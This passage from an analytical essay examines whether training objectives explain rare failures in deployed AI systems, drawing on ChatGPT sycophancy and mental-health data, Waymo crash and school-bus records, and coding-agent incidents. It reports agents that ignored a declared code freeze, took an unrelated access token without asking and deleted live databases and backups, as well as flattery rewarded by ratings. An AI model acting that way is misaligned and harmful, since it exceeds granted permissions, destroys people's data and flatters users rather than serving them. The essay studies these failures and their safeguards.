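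This case gives the strongest grounds here for blaming the training objective, because the developer itself blames it. But the problem was too common to count as a rare failure. The objective gave too much weight to the wrong quantity, and a CVaR limit on users' ratings would not have fixed the problem, because the harmful flattery often got high ratings. The ratings left out something that mattered, as the scores do with pooled raters in the theory of reward models.

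OpenAI also changed how it decides on releases. Previously, only safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, could block a launch. The company committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block one too, even when A/B results are good and the evidence is only qualitative. A blocking condition works like a constraint, because good scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, give testers' impressions more weight and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

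### Rare conversations among hundreds of millions of users

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often such conversations occur and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the answers.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Reduction in bad answers in real use | Good answers on hard tests, before and after |
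|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

(The reduction in the first row covers difficult mental health conversations in general. In the second row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

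OpenAI had said that spring that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people a week who may be in danger. The number ChatGPT fails depends on what share of them get a bad answer. OpenAI reports how much that share fell in real use, but not the share itself. If 1% of the 750,000 got a bad answer before the update, that would be 7,500 people a week, and a 65% reduction would leave about 2,600. If the original rate was 10%, both numbers would be ten times higher.

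The hard tests can't supply the missing share, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures. The updated model still gave bad answers to 9% of the test conversations about suicide. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the model's safety documentation, says the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health drew on cases that existing models did not yet handle well. Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate progress, because a new model with different weaknesses will do better on a test built around its predecessor's weaknesses. On the mental health test, the rate of bad answers fell by 89%, compared with 65% in real use.

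Even the prevalence figures are uncertain. A million messages would contain about 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. Counting all of the roughly 1,090 flagged messages would make the signs seem 11 times as common as they are. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change considerably. The answers are also hard to judge. Clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

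Still, the fall in bad answers is evidence that ordinary training can reduce rare harm. Clinicians wrote ideal answers for the model to learn from, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a guarantee for each conversation. In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But this training concentrated on conversations that make up a tiny share of everyday use, much as Waymo's researchers trained simulated cars on the hardest scenarios. Training to improve the average over all conversations might not have had the same effect. OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and made crisis hotlines easier to reach, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

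Some risks are visible only over a whole conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier that its safeguards needed to be more reliable in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes missed harmful content because they rated it as less severe than it was. In October it reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

A later OpenAI post on recognizing context describes safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT notice danger signs that build up gradually. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. The summaries therefore didn't make these chats noticeably less pleasant, but a test of average user preference would also give a developer no reason to add them.

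### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the strongest average records of any deployed AI system. The table, from Waymo's public safety data, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
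|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, against a benchmark of about 58. The count is small, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 9, which is still 85% below the benchmark. Serious crashes have therefore fallen at least as much as milder ones. Many serious crashes probably have the same causes as milder ones, such as inattention or late braking, so a driver who makes fewer of these mistakes has fewer crashes of both kinds.

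The record is weaker for individual cities and for deaths. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The whole fleet has driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need to drive without a death to show a death rate no worse than the American average. But the published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how Waymo's death rate compares with that average.

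Independent researchers have confirmed the general pattern with older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

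### How much of Waymo's driving is imitation

This record is not a test of imitation learning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, but its cars have since driven much farther by themselves than people drove to collect data. Waymo now also trains the system by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A separate model identifies poor behavior in drives, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the system to learn from.

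Imitation is still part of Waymo's training. The cars run small models that learn from larger ones, and the better alternatives are in effect demonstrations. Waymo doesn't say how much each kind of training contributes. The mixture resembles the one Lu and colleagues tested in simulation, where adding a safety reward to imitation reduced failures in difficult traffic.

Waymo also doesn't rely on training alone. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a second onboard system that checks every path the driving model proposes. If a path risks a collision, exceeds a physical limit or breaks a traffic law, this system is supposed to stop the car from taking it. Like Geiger and Straehle's safety layer, the check applies at every moment of every drive. But it is itself an AI system, and Waymo has not published a proof that it works. The low crash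 rate can't show how much of the benefit comes from better average driving and how much comes from this check.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving past them. In December, the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

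Waymo explained the cause in a filing that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo broadly released software that used a different method to predict what other road users would do. While a car waited for a school bus, this software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the problem.

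The explanation is that two rules conflicted, and a change elsewhere in the software exposed the conflict. The filing doesn't mention imitation or average rewards, so it gives little reason to blame the training objective. The case still shows that a good average can coexist with a repeated failure in one situation. Every affected car had the same flaw, but none of the incidents added to the crash rate because nobody was hit. Waymo fixed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying still for the bus.

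Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17 and said that its cars were now better than human drivers in such situations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that the Austin school district had reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a November 24 email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, cites a letter from the district documenting 19 incidents in Austin alone.

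A case from January 12, 2026, had a different cause. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Austin stopped and asked a remote worker whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Retraining the driving model would not have corrected that answer. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including some driven by people.

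In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. But the period after the fix was much longer than the two months before it, so this could be true even if incidents became less frequent. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following year, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real numbers aren't public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

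### Closed freeways

That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state had already restricted the service in May over similar incidents, and Waymo had made corrections. After the new incidents, the regulator called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

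Waymo's crash statistics don't help much in judging this decision, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. A car can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets and still be dangerous around freeway construction. Waymo's strongest evidence was an average over other kinds of driving, whereas the regulator acted on a specific kind of episode that had not yet hurt anyone.

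Software updates cause a similar problem over time. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. For example, the software released in September 2025 introduced the school bus flaw, which earlier driving could not have revealed.

### Deleted databases

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands as well as write code. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database contained data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent evidently made them anyway.

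A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* draws on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Gizmochina, the agent was working in a test environment when it found that some account credentials didn't match. Without asking Crane, it searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

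A single command deleted PocketOS's data. It also deleted the backups because of how the hosting company, Railway, stored them. PocketOS was down for 30 hours.

Training may have caused this, but that is a guess, because neither case comes with evidence about how the model was trained or how often it does such things. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks can learn to work around obstacles, which helps on most tasks. If one workaround in a million destroys a database, the average reward barely changes. The model may also have mistaken the live volume for a test one, which could happen under any objective.

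The surrounding system explains the damage more clearly. If the token had not allowed anyone to delete live data, the agent could not have used it to do so in any episode. Restricting the token this way gives a narrow per-episode guarantee without retraining or an estimate of the failure rate. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't find another token with broader permissions. Separate backups would have made the mistake recoverable, though they would not have prevented it.

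Even basic facts about the PocketOS case are uncertain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, describes significant data loss, but it is an AI-generated summary. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, but that a full reconstruction would take weeks.

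### What case reports can't show

None of these cases includes a comparison system that differs only in its training objective. The previous version of GPT-4o comes closest, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps show whether the cars make roads safer, but not whether the same cars would have done better under a CVaR limit or worse under pure imitation.

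The number of episodes is often missing too. Suppose one coding agent deletes five databases in 10 million sessions and another deletes one in 100,000 sessions. The second is 20 times as likely to delete a database in a given session, even though the first gets more bad publicity. IIHS had this problem with two other driverless car companies. It counted 50 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but couldn't calculate crash rates because neither company had disclosed its mileage.

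A case becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to report it. Crane's post about the deleted database had 4.5 million views, while agents that stop and ask for permission rarely make the news. Public reports can also miss failures, because a company may keep an embarrassing one quiet, and a user who enjoyed a chatbot's bad advice has no reason to complain.

Companies with very many users could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning users to models trained under different objectives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful conversations from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, a company would need about 4.7 million conversations in each group. It would expect about 47 harmful conversations in one group and 24 in the other. An automatic judge's false alarms could easily hide that difference, so human reviewers would have to check the flagged conversations.
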